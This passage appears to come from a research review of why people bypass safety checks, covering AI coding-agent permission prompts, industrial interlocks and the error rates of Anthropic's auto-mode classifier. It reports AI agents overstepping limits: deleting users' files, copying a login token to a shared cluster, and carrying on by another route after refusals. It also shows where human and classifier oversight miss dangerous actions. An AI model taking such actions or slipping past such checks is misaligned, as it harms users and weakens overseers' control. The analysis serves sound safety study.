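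This reading is sensible, but the averages don't show that the people who approve everything automatically are the same people who interrupt often. They might rarely interrupt, while users who still answer prompts interrupt often. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which would need more correction whatever the settings.

Users' reasons for interrupting agents suggest that interrupting is a poor substitute for a check on danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Users also interrupted because they had enough help already, wanted to take the next step themselves, or had changed the requirements. Stopping a harmful action isn't among these five reasons, although the list is not exhaustive and Anthropic's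 own model sorted the reasons. Interrupting also works only if the user sees the problem in time. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, and an agent can delete a folder in less than a second.

Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. If they intervened less because the agent had improved, their growing trust had some basis. However, an agent could get better at completing tasks without getting better at avoiding damage along the way.

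People also supervised other companies' agents less on more complicated work. The study found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Both figures are probably overestimates, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may stop doing it on long tasks even if they don't trust the agent more.

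### What developers say they do

Logs record an approval but not how much attention someone gave it, a question that two surveys from 2026 covered. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed developers who use coding agents. They recruited participants through social media and a paid panel in August and September, and kept 203 of 583 submissions. Most of the discarded submissions came from people who had finished implausibly fast.

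Of the 203 respondents, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Fewer did so when the agent wanted to read passwords and other sensitive files (21%) than when it wanted to use the internet or connected tools (36%).

Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others. The survey had only about 100 people in each group, so it could have missed a fairly large difference between them.

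A developer can test code and come back to it later, but approving a command means predicting, in the middle of other work, what it will do, and the command may leave no trace in the code. The habit of inspecting diffs, which display the lines an agent has changed, did seem to carry over to approvals. Developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve destructive commands and three other risky types of action without close review. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives developers something concrete to check.

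Oddly, 70% of developers aware of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported none. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both their awareness of problems and their approval habits.

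Knowing about incidents probably doesn't make anyone careless. The survey's examples of worrying practices included passwords written into generated code, and a developer who has heard of that has a reason to read the code, but not the prompts. Some people also tend to choose more options and higher ratings in any questionnaire, which would produce a link between the two answers, although the result held without the respondents who had given identical answers for all seven actions. Still, the survey makes it doubtful that news of other people's losses is enough to make developers read prompts.

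Contrary to expectation, the 65 developers who worked on systems where a failure could hurt people or disrupt operations also reported more approval without close review than other developers for six of the seven types of action. They may have had other protections, such as a separate test environment. Across the whole sample, though, developers who gave their agents more freedom didn't report using more safeguards.

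Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose several answers. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

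These respondents probably overstate how careful they are. In answer to another question, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, though only 48% said they read the requests carefully. Both surveys also rely on volunteers, who may have stronger opinions about agents than other developers do.

Many respondents filtered requests by type. About 77% said they were more careful with requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% with unexpected ones. A quarter looked mainly at the command or the title. A better alarm would automate the filtering done by a developer who glances at each prompt for signs of deletion and approves the rest.

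The interviews give better evidence of why attention declines. One practitioner worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another often approved requests without much thought when rushing to deliver something. A third complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the purpose of a fast tool, and sometimes bypassed the prompts straight away. Salerno and colleagues warn designers against software that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, since a long run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference.

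### Developers who tighten permissions

Some developers add restrictions. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 22% wanted the agent to ask for permission every time. About half set limits in advance, and one interviewee's team listed directories the agent could not touch and commands it could not use. Over half said they would never let an agent act with full administrator rights. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 53% restricted what their agents could access.

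In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional engineers and watched them work between November 2025 and January 2026. Some of these engineers had also begun restricting their agents' permissions on their own initiative, without guidance from employers or support from the tools. But during the coding task, none of the engineers put security requirements in their first instructions to the AI, even though some had just described the relevant risks in the interview.

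The same person can loosen some safeguards while tightening others. Some of the practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues gave their agents blanket approval but kept certain commands, credentials or sensitive code off-limits. This could be safer than half-reading and approving 200 prompts a day.

How much freedom developers give their agents seems to depend more on the developer than on the kind of work. Wu and colleagues asked developers about this for 11 kinds of work, such as testing, planning and security. Differences between developers accounted for about 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between the kinds of work for about 2%. If developers gave agents less freedom in riskier work, the kind of work should have mattered much more. In many agents, permissions apply to a whole session or project, so a developer who relaxes them for a harmless task may leave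 them relaxed for a riskier one.

### Losses with approvals off

In December 2025, the programmer Willison (2025) published the explanation Claude Code gave after deleting most of the files on a user's Mac. The command was supposed to remove three project folders, but it also named the user's entire home directory. The user appears to have run the agent without approvals since that option first existed, with no earlier trouble. If so, experience had given the user good reason to be confident, and Rasmussen's theory predicts that people come close to an accident in this way.

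A prompt might not have saved the files. The command listed three ordinary folders and then the home directory, which appeared only as `~/`. A careful reader would probably have noticed those two characters, but someone on the 150th prompt of the day might have missed them.

A developer named Wolak suffered a similar loss without bypassing the permission checks, according to Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*. He lost every file he owned on a system because the checks did not detect, before he approved the command, that it would expand into something destructive. Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, also describes a case from 28 November 2025 in which the agent had created a folder named with a single tilde. When it later tried to delete this folder, the operating system took the tilde to mean the home directory. A person who read that command might well have thought it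 correct, since the folder did have that name.

Other reports are weaker evidence. *How to Stop Claude Code from Deleting Your Files* (yurukusa, 2026) collects complaints from Claude Code's public issue tracker and promotes a tool to prevent such losses. One user reported that the agent deleted all the keys they needed to log in to other machines, without showing a prompt. They were in auto mode, where a classifier, instead of the user, decides whether to allow an action. The user had therefore replaced one protection with another, which failed, rather than running with none.

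This section covers mistakes at AI companies only if somebody chose to relax a safeguard. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent copied an engineer's login token to a shared computing cluster. Anthropic blames such incidents on an overeager model and does not mention anyone switching off a check. The incidents are evidence that agents make dangerous mistakes, but they do not explain why people bypass protections.

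In the one remaining case, the approvals were apparently off, but the only evidence is the user's report. Even a long list of such cases would prove little without a comparison. If a quarter of sessions start with the checks bypassed, about a quarter of losses should come from those sessions even if the approval prompts make no difference. Evidence that the bypass is dangerous would have to show that these sessions account for a clearly larger share of losses than of work, after allowing for the longer and riskier tasks that people may run that way.

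### Weariness, trust and distrust

Fatigue is the reason with the most direct support. The practitioners interviewed by Salerno and colleagues described tiring of repeated requests, and one said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. Anthropic is a vendor describing a satisfied customer, but its account agrees with what people told researchers who had no product to sell.

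Trust in the agent is also a well-documented reason for relaxing oversight. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 32% said they watched less closely after the agent had proved reliable, and 57% were more willing to grant permission if they trusted the tool or its maker. Trust often develops together with weariness, because a hundred harmless prompts both tire a developer and suggest that the agent is reliable. A developer who then stops reading the prompts may be unable to say whether trust or weariness was the main reason.

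The survey by Wu and colleagues gives a slight reason to doubt that people stop reading prompts mainly because they trust agents. If that were the main reason, respondents who knew of agents going wrong should have read more closely, but they reported reading less closely. Most respondents also said they were very worried about unsafe commands and excessive permissions. People who are worried and still don't read the prompts are probably short of time or patience. But developers whose own agents have always behaved well may still trust them, even after hearing about other people's losses.

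Some people bypass the prompts for reasons that fit none of the three motives. Nuro, a company that develops self-driving vehicles, runs research agents overnight in auto mode, according to Anthropic. With manual approval, an agent would stop at its first prompt and wait until somebody arrived in the morning. Nuro's engineers are like the German machine operators who could not do a task with the guard working. Others rely on a second protection. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82% of respondents were more willing to grant permission when the agent worked in an isolated environment. They may trust neither the agent nor the prompt and still have good reason to click yes.

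Distrust of the safety layer is the best-supported motive in the laboratory, but it is nearly absent among people running AI agents. A permission prompt that makes no claim about danger can't be wrong about it, so people have little reason to stop trusting it. They could still come to doubt that their answers have any effect. One practitioner told Salerno and colleagues that after being refused permission several times, an agent stopped asking and continued the work, apparently by another route, so the practitioner couldn't tell whether the refusals still held. This practitioner was still reading the requests, despite finding it exhausting.

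## Experiments on people supervising AI agents

Usage logs show that developers approve nearly every permission prompt, but not whether they would notice a dangerous one. To test this, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one ordinary prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command could not run, because only the prompt's text had changed.

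The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while Anthropic's classifier gate stopped 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring commands to pass both the classifier and the tester would have given hardly more protection than the classifier alone, since the two together stopped 943 commands. The testers caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so some commands were probably harder for both to catch.

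### What an approval meant

With this many testers, the margin of error on the 13.6% is only about two percentage points. The meaning of the approvals is less certain. The testers had no files or projects of their own at stake, and people have little reason to protect an environment they know exists only for a test. Some may have read the command, seen that it was destructive and approved it anyway. Anthropic reports only whether testers approved, so readers can't tell how many did this and how many never read the prompt. If half of the 910 who approved had noticed the danger, people would have spotted 57% of the dangerous commands, about four times the published rate but still well below the classifier's 89%.

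Other parts of the design should have made the testers more careful than a developer at work. They knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. They also saw one clearly dangerous command per session, which is probably far more than most developers see. But a single command per tester can't show whether anyone paid attention consistently. A tester who caught it may have read every prompt or just happened to look closely at that one.

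Anthropic had the same interest in this result as in the usage figures from the same announcement. The announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands, so outsiders can't judge whether they were easy for the classifier to catch. It also doesn't report how many safe commands the testers and the classifier blocked. A classifier that blocked 89% of all commands, safe or dangerous, would have had the same score but been useless. In ordinary use the classifier is evidently more selective, because only about 10% of sessions at Gusto include a denial.

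The announcement describes the participants as professional testers, but the caption of Anthropic's chart calls them "paid developers". The difference matters because someone who doesn't know what a shell command does can't recognise a dangerous one, however carefully they read it.

No independent team appears to have repeated the study. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) offers the nearest comparison. In it, 80 unpaid volunteers reviewed an agent's requests, each making 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. The 20 volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt stopped 45% of the unsafe requests and approved 92% of the safe ones. They stopped unsafe requests at more than three times the testers' rate, even though many of the violations depended on earlier steps that the prompt didn't show.

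Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) got a much lower figure in *Are You Sure?*. They gave 303 people realistic jobs, such as choosing the best candidate for a post, and an agent that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the attack. These participants were trying to finish a job, whereas the volunteers were there to judge requests. Anthropic's testers, who thought they were in a coding study, did about as badly as Li and Dai's participants.

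### Approval, model review and standing rules

In the second experiment, people could decide some matters in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited Americans from outside the software industry and kept 113 of 121 submissions. Participants supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and a wrap-up. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond those tasks. For example, it tried to buy a $25 airport lounge pass and to read the user's private messages.

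One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, a language model let eight actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, this model couldn't block anything. It referred all seven overreach actions, so the participant decided each one. The third group began by writing four standing rules, for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

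| | Approve every action | Model review | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Time spent, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference from the group that had to approve each action remained statistically significant, but the difference from the model-review group did not. Nearly all the necessary actions went ahead in every group, so those two groups didn't block more overreach by refusing everything.

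The rules failed mostly because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which sent the decision back to them later in the day, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had explicitly approved 133, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules. Even if those 15 had all been blocked, the group would have stopped only 46% of the overreach, still the lowest rate of the three groups.

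One reason for choosing "ask" is that the categories were broad. A "never" rule for spending would have stopped the lounge pass, but also the airport ride the user had requested. That doesn't explain participants' rules on private information, where every action in the simulated day was overreach. Only ten of the 35 participants chose "never" for this category, and 36 of the 70 attempts to read private information went ahead. But participants couldn't have known in advance that none of those attempts would be useful.

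The high approval rate among people with their own rules is harder to explain. Part of the difference comes from who received the prompts. People who had chosen "never" would probably have refused, but their rules blocked the action automatically, so the assistant didn't ask them. This can't account for the overall result, though, which includes those blocked actions. Perhaps people who had written rules felt they had already dealt with the risk, or took a request as a sign that their rules were working. Yan's data can't confirm either explanation, because the groups differed in several ways at once.

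Across all three groups, participants explicitly approved 371 of the 386 overreach actions that went ahead (96%). Some of those approvals were reasonable. Nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but does no obvious harm. Without the phone call, the approval rates fall to 32%, 40% and 61%, in the same order as before. Overreach in this study means acting without authority, and it was much milder than the commands Anthropic planted.

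Yan registered the main analyses in advance, which makes the result more credible than a pattern found afterwards. Yan first assigned people to the groups at random, but then recruited more people for the rules group alone because its recruitment had fallen behind. The gaps were slightly larger among the first, fully randomised participants, though only 16 of them had written rules. No participant could lose real money or have real messages read.

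### Checking finished code

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers reviewed an agent's finished code instead of approving its actions. The agent wrote a short Python function straight into the file, and the programmer decided whether it was good enough to hand over. Unlike someone answering a permission prompt, the programmer could run, test and change the code.

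Each programmer did six tasks. The agent's code was correct in two of them. In another two it had a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail and came with a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the check. In a billing task, for instance, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them.

Programmers fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39%). After 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily noticed the visible defects, but the study forced them to, because nobody could hand over code until the check passed, so the difference between the two kinds of defect is weak evidence of how alert they were.

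In 65 of the 71 tasks, the programmers did something beyond the compulsory check, such as running the code or asking the agent about it. In 23 tasks they ran only a general check, like rerunning the supplied example, which would not have exposed the defect. In five they tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there, and in another five their own test exposed the defect but they misread the result. Running the wrong test can let faulty code through, but unlike approving prompts unread, it does not bypass a safety layer.

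The automatic check resembles an alarm that raises no false alarms but misses many hazards. It gave no warning in four tasks, two of which contained a defect. The instructions had told the programmers that the check covered only basic functions, but one of them still said of the check and the test cases, "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". This suggests that some programmers relied too much on the absence of a warning.

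Experience with programming helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The share of programmers who fixed the defect also ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another, so the overall 39% depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

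### Fewer catches late in the session

In Anthropic's experiment, testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate stayed flat.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result compares testers who saw it early with others who saw it late, rather than tracking anyone's attention as it declined. The comparison is sound if chance decided when each tester saw the command. Otherwise, people who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth one, and they would have done badly at any point. The announcement doesn't say how the vendor decided when each tester would see the command, or how many testers were in each group.

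If the decline is real, tiredness is the obvious explanation. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled a reviewer who tires as requests accumulate, but presented the results as a reason to study real people, not as evidence about them. The older alarm experiments suggest that testers may instead have learned what to expect, like the students who matched their answers to the odds. After 50 harmless prompts, a tester has good reason to expect another.

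A simple calculation shows how far learning alone could go. Suppose a tester starts with no idea how common dangerous commands are and judges only by counting. After n harmless prompts, a standard rule of probability puts the chance that the next one is dangerous at:

1 / (n + 2)

That is 17% after four prompts, 5% after 18 and 2% after 50. If testers rejected prompts at the rate they expected danger, their rejections would fall at least as steeply as Anthropic found, even if no one got tired. The comparison is only rough, because real testers start with some expectations, and one who reads a clearly dangerous command can judge it by its content as well as by a count of earlier prompts.

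In the alarm experiments, at least a quarter of the alarms were true, so the students kept being reminded that hazards existed. The testers had no such reminder until the planted command appeared. Their results therefore give some evidence about rare hazards, which the older experiments left out. When roughly one prompt in 50 is dangerous, people seem to let nearly all the dangerous ones through, as probability matching predicts. The results don't confirm matching, because that would also require knowing how often the testers rejected safe prompts.

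Yan's results fit this account less well. Overreach made up seven of 18 prompts when people had to approve every action, and seven of ten under model review. If people matched their answers to the odds, they would have refused more often under model review, but they refused slightly less often. Ten prompts may have been too few for them to notice the difference.

The study of programmers gives a little more evidence that expectation matters. Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers their results after three tasks, and the share of silent defects the programmers fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. Their physical arousal, measured by a watch, fell over the same period. Tiredness would have made them worse, although practice could also have helped. Programmers fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible one, but only one of 11 when a correct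 task came in between. A single correct task may have been enough to make them relax again, but the one-in-11 figure comes from only six people, and the researchers treat it as suggestive.

A rest break would help to separate the two explanations, because it should restore a tired tester's attention but leave an experienced tester's expectations much as they were. An obviously dangerous prompt should change those expectations without relieving tiredness. To follow the same person over time, researchers would need to plant several dangerous commands per session. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in agents' output and tracking whether people disagree with the agent less as time passes. The planted errors might keep people alert, so researchers would have to space them far apart.

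### Distrust and the missing off switch

None of the three experiments measured distrust of the safeguard. Anthropic recorded whether testers approved a command, not what they thought of the prompts. Yan asked people about effort, uncertainty, control, understanding and willingness to use the system. People felt highly in control in all three groups, including the one that let most overreach through. The programmers rated their own confidence and thoroughness. Nobody asked participants whether they believed the safeguard could distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones, or compared an accurate safeguard with an inaccurate one that interrupted equally often.

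Other experiments measured trust in the agent. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer-science students used an agent for five everyday tasks. They trusted it least when it emailed a professor (3.10 out of 5), which was also when they most wanted it to ask first (4.65). They had used the agent for only 45 minutes, and may feel differently about prompts after a month. Li and colleagues found that security warnings often made people trust the agent more, because they took the warnings as a sign of openness. If that is common, a safeguard could weaken people's supervision even while they approve of it.

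No published experiment appears to have let people supervising an AI agent switch the safeguard off altogether, either. Yan's "allow" rules come closest, since each one removed the prompts for a whole category of actions. Participants chose "allow" for only ten of 140 rules. By contrast, a quarter of real Claude Code sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. But Yan's participants had little time to tire of the prompts. They wrote their rules before answering any, and those who approved everything spent less than two and a half minutes doing so.

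An experiment that let people turn off the safety layer would have to last for hours and give them something to lose, such as a bonus that shrinks when the agent does damage. If a detector chose which actions needed approval, researchers could vary its accuracy while keeping the number of prompts the same. This would help to separate distrust of the detector from weariness with the prompts, as with ordinary alarms.

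## What happens when the protection is changed instead of the operator

A firm whose machinists keep defeating an interlock can train, warn or discipline them. It can also fit an interlock that nobody can switch off, let machinists switch off the existing one briefly and in full view, or alter the machine so that nobody needs to switch it off. Companies that sell AI agents have the same choices with permission prompts, and Anthropic has replaced most of its prompts with an automatic check.

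### Taking the override away

Removing the override makes the most sense where a person has no time to use it well, as in the last 1.2 seconds at Tempe. It also protects people who have no say in a bypass. DGUV points out that a permanent bypass endangers anyone who works at the machine without knowing about it.

Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, a person who remotely supervises autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless warehouse vehicle, may only stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position. Even these commands must work only while the supervisor can see where the machine is moving and its protective devices are operational. The machine must also perform its safety functions by itself, whatever the supervisor orders. A supervisor who is sure that the obstacle detector is wrong therefore cannot make the machine drive on. The firm loses some time when the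 detector is wrong, but a supervisor cannot cause a collision by mistakenly overriding it.

This works because a machine on the ground, unlike an aircraft in flight, can usually stop safely. A flight crew may need an override, as on Lufthansa 1829, where the crew had to disable a protection that was acting on readings from frozen sensors. A designer who removes the override assumes that the protection will never cause harm by acting.

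The other objection is that some people can't do their work with the protection on. Many of the bypassed machines in the 2006 German study had no safe way to do manual work, and a stronger lock would not have provided one. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, still recommends making interlocks harder to defeat, because people may defeat an easy one even when they gain little from it. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the current standard for interlocks, EN ISO 14119:2025, has a chapter on how to do this.

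KAN's *Machine safety* (2012), an article from a German commission on safety standards, recommends that manufacturers first give people as little reason as possible to defeat the protection, then make defeating it difficult, and then make the machine detect any bypass. The order is sensible, because people will put up with a lot of difficulty if the reward is large enough. If a bypass takes three hours to make and saves ten minutes a day, the operator recovers that time in 18 working days.

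### Bypasses that expire

Process plants need bypasses because engineers have to test and repair safety devices while the plant runs. The international standard IEC 61511, as quoted by Instrumentation Tools, a website for instrument engineers, lets a plant keep running with a safety device bypassed only after a hazard analysis of the compensating measures. Passages quoted in *Bypasses by any name are risky. Time for a rethink?*, a white paper from Schneider Electric, which sells safety systems, also call for limits on how long the plant may run this way.

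Suppose a storage tank has a device that stops the filling when the level gets too high, and its sensor breaks. Before bypassing the device, the operator has to establish that the sensor is wrong and the tank isn't full. The operators at Three Mile Island got a similar judgement wrong. While an engineer replaces the sensor, someone might watch a second gauge and stand ready to stop the filling by hand.

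The time limit matters because the bypass does harm only if the hazard occurs during it. If the tank would overfill once in ten years without the device, the chance of an overfill is about 1 in 11,000 during an eight-hour bypass and about 1 in 10 during a year-long one.

A similar limit on the Alaskan terrain switch would have helped pilots who forgot to turn the alerts back on. But a pilot flying legally at 500 feet all afternoon would have had to press a ten-minute switch six times an hour, and would probably soon have done it without looking outside, as reflexively as people approve prompts. Expiry works best when the bypass lasts about as long as the reason for it, as with a repair, but low cloud over Alaska can last for days.

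Making a bypass visible helps only if someone who objects to it can end it. Plants commonly log active bypasses so the next shift knows about them. On the Deepwater Horizon, the crew might have learned from such a log, before going to sleep, that the general alarm was inhibited. But according to the technician's testimony, the managers had ordered the bypass, and they would presumably have renewed it whenever it expired.

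Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, applies the idea of a visible override to AI agents. Bui's open-source agent, OpenDev, has five safety layers, ranging from instructions in the model's prompt to scripts that let users block particular actions. One of its design principles is that the developer should be able to see and override everything the system does, including its safety vetoes. But OpenDev also supports permissions that persist, so an override made for one task can outlast the reason for it.

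### Scoring the incentive

The German accident insurers' research institute developed a method for estimating how much incentive people have to bypass a machine's protections. The method is part of EN ISO 14119. DGUV's *MaSeM* describes the free web application that the institute offers for it. Someone familiar with the machine lists its operating modes, its protective devices and every task people do in the area each device protects. For each task, they record what a worker would gain by bypassing the device, such as faster production or a better view, and rate how large the gain is. The application calculates the incentive from these ratings.

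The ratings don't matter if the task is impossible with the protection working. According to DGUV's *A new app* (2018), which describes an earlier version, a machine is unsafe if the selected operating mode doesn't permit the task or if nobody can do it without defeating the protective device. If the machinist can't see through the closed door to watch the tool approach the metal, the lathe fails regardless of its ratings.

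Tomei offers a rougher version with 11 questions, such as whether defeating the safeguard would reduce physical effort or interruptions. He recommends scoring each answer and also setting a limit for the total. A guard that is slightly heavy, slow and in the way could pass every question, and operators could still disconnect it.

Scoring lets a firm apply the cost-benefit theory before anybody gets hurt. But it focuses on what people gain from bypassing, and largely leaves out whether the crew already treats bypassing as normal or the supervisor overlooks it. The result also depends on who does the scoring, because a designer who rates a guard as easy to lift may never have lifted it forty times in a shift.

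The tool tested in *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* sorts possible incentives for bypassing into five groups and rates the probability of bypassing as low, moderate, significant or high. A firm can then start with the machines rated highest. These ratings are forecasts, and the firm would have to count bypasses afterwards to check their accuracy.

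### Special modes for set-up work

In DGUV's newer survey, 63% of respondents said that people most often defeat safeguards to find and clear faults, 52% named set-up and adjustment, and 51% named repair. Workers usually need to watch the machine move during each of these tasks.

Computer & Automation's *Machine protection* describes a simple solution, a set-up mode that lets the machine run with its door open, but only at a safely reduced speed and with some functions disabled. The operator also has to use an enabling switch, which typically lets the machine move only while someone holds it. The manufacturer has in effect built in a way to bypass the door protection and added other protections to replace it.

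Some work takes longer than anyone can reasonably be expected to hold a switch. KAN's *"Process observation" operating mode* gives the example of a long, difficult job on an expensive workpiece. Standards for machining centres now include a further mode for such cases, which the article calls a last resort. This mode relies partly on carefully chosen and trained workers, and on managers strictly controlling the key to the mode switch.

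Britain's Health and Safety Executive objected that these special modes don't satisfy European machinery law, partly because manufacturers could do more by technical means. The article, co-written by the chair of the standards group for machining centres, replies that nobody has reported an accident in these modes. That is reassuring only if many people use the modes and would report an accident. The regulator is right that a closed door protects people better than a trained worker with a key. But where operators would otherwise defeat the interlock, the special mode is probably an improvement.

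Operators could also start using a set-up mode for ordinary production. In its guide, DGUV tells manufacturers to make this difficult or impossible. The mode's reduced speed should do much to discourage it, since operators with production targets don't want to run the machine slowly.

Good before-and-after evidence for any of these remedies is scarce. When DGUV asked the safety professionals in its survey what they thought prevents bypassing, 72% chose "intelligent" safeguards, such as cameras that can tell people from machinery, and 67% chose a clear commitment from management. Only 42% chose safeguards that are easier to use, although KAN ranks removing the incentive first.

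The American car counts are closer to a trial, because more drivers left their lane systems on as manufacturers added gentle steering or braking, though the mix of cars also changed. Hospitals could compare wards before and after cutting their alarms. To tell whether the wards had become safer as well as quieter, they would have to count the emergencies that the removed alarms would have caught and time how quickly nurses answered the remaining alarms.

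### How auto mode decides

Auto mode, Anthropic's replacement for most permission prompts, is meant to remove the reason for bypassing them. Many of the agent's actions skip review. The agent can read files and search text freely because neither changes anything. It can also edit files inside the project, because the developer can inspect and undo the edits with version control, which stores earlier versions of the code. Narrow rules the user has written, such as permission to run a code formatter, still apply.

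Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. Anthropic also suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run any code, because otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would never reach the classifier. The suspended rules take effect again when the user switches to another mode.

The classifier starts with a fast check, in which a language model gives a one-word answer, without reasoning, on whether to block the action. In this check, the model is instructed to block when in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the fast check flags an action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.

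In both checks, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages the agent has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to allow an action, and an attacker's text on a web page can't reach the classifier directly. The drawback is that the classifier sometimes can't tell whether the agent looked up a detail or made it up.

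The classifier checks whether the user authorised an action, so an action can help with the user's task and still fail the check. In Anthropic's example, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job" on a shared computing cluster. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user had never named that job, and it could have belonged to somebody else.

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. The agent may ask the user, but it usually continues with a different approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for approval. If the agent is running from a script with nobody there to ask, the program stops.

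In August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Scripted sessions still started in manual mode.

### Error rates and what a block means

Anthropic published the classifier's error rates in March 2026. It measured them on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real cases of an agent overreaching, and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

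| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check removes about 95% of the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is uncertain because it is based on about nine misses in 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found these cases because an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

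In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has tried rewording the classifier's instructions but has found no fix whose benefits outweigh its drawbacks. A user who carefully reviews the agent's actions has an advantage here, because they know what they meant by the request.

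The share of blocks that are correct depends on the share of actions that are dangerous, which Anthropic hasn't published. If 1 in 1,000 of the actions that reach the classifier were dangerous, a million actions would include 1,000 dangerous ones, of which the classifier would block 830. It would also block 3,996 of the 999,000 harmless ones. About 17% of its blocks would therefore be correct (the match with the 17% miss rate is a coincidence), compared with 0.1% of prompts if one appeared before every action.

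| Assumed share of dangerous actions | Correct: prompt before every action | Correct: fast check alone | Correct: both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 17% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 10% | 68% |

If 1 in 1,000 such actions were dangerous, a developer whose agent takes 200 a day would get about one block a day instead of 200 prompts. A dangerous action would run about once every 29 working days with the classifier, compared with about once every five with no check.

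Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully. Few of the 1,053 testers in its experiment seem to have reviewed actions that carefully. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

### Results in use

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on sessions from May and June that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful each session was and how clearly the user had asked for the harmful action. The agent had done unrequested harm at least as serious as deleting rows from a company's live database in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

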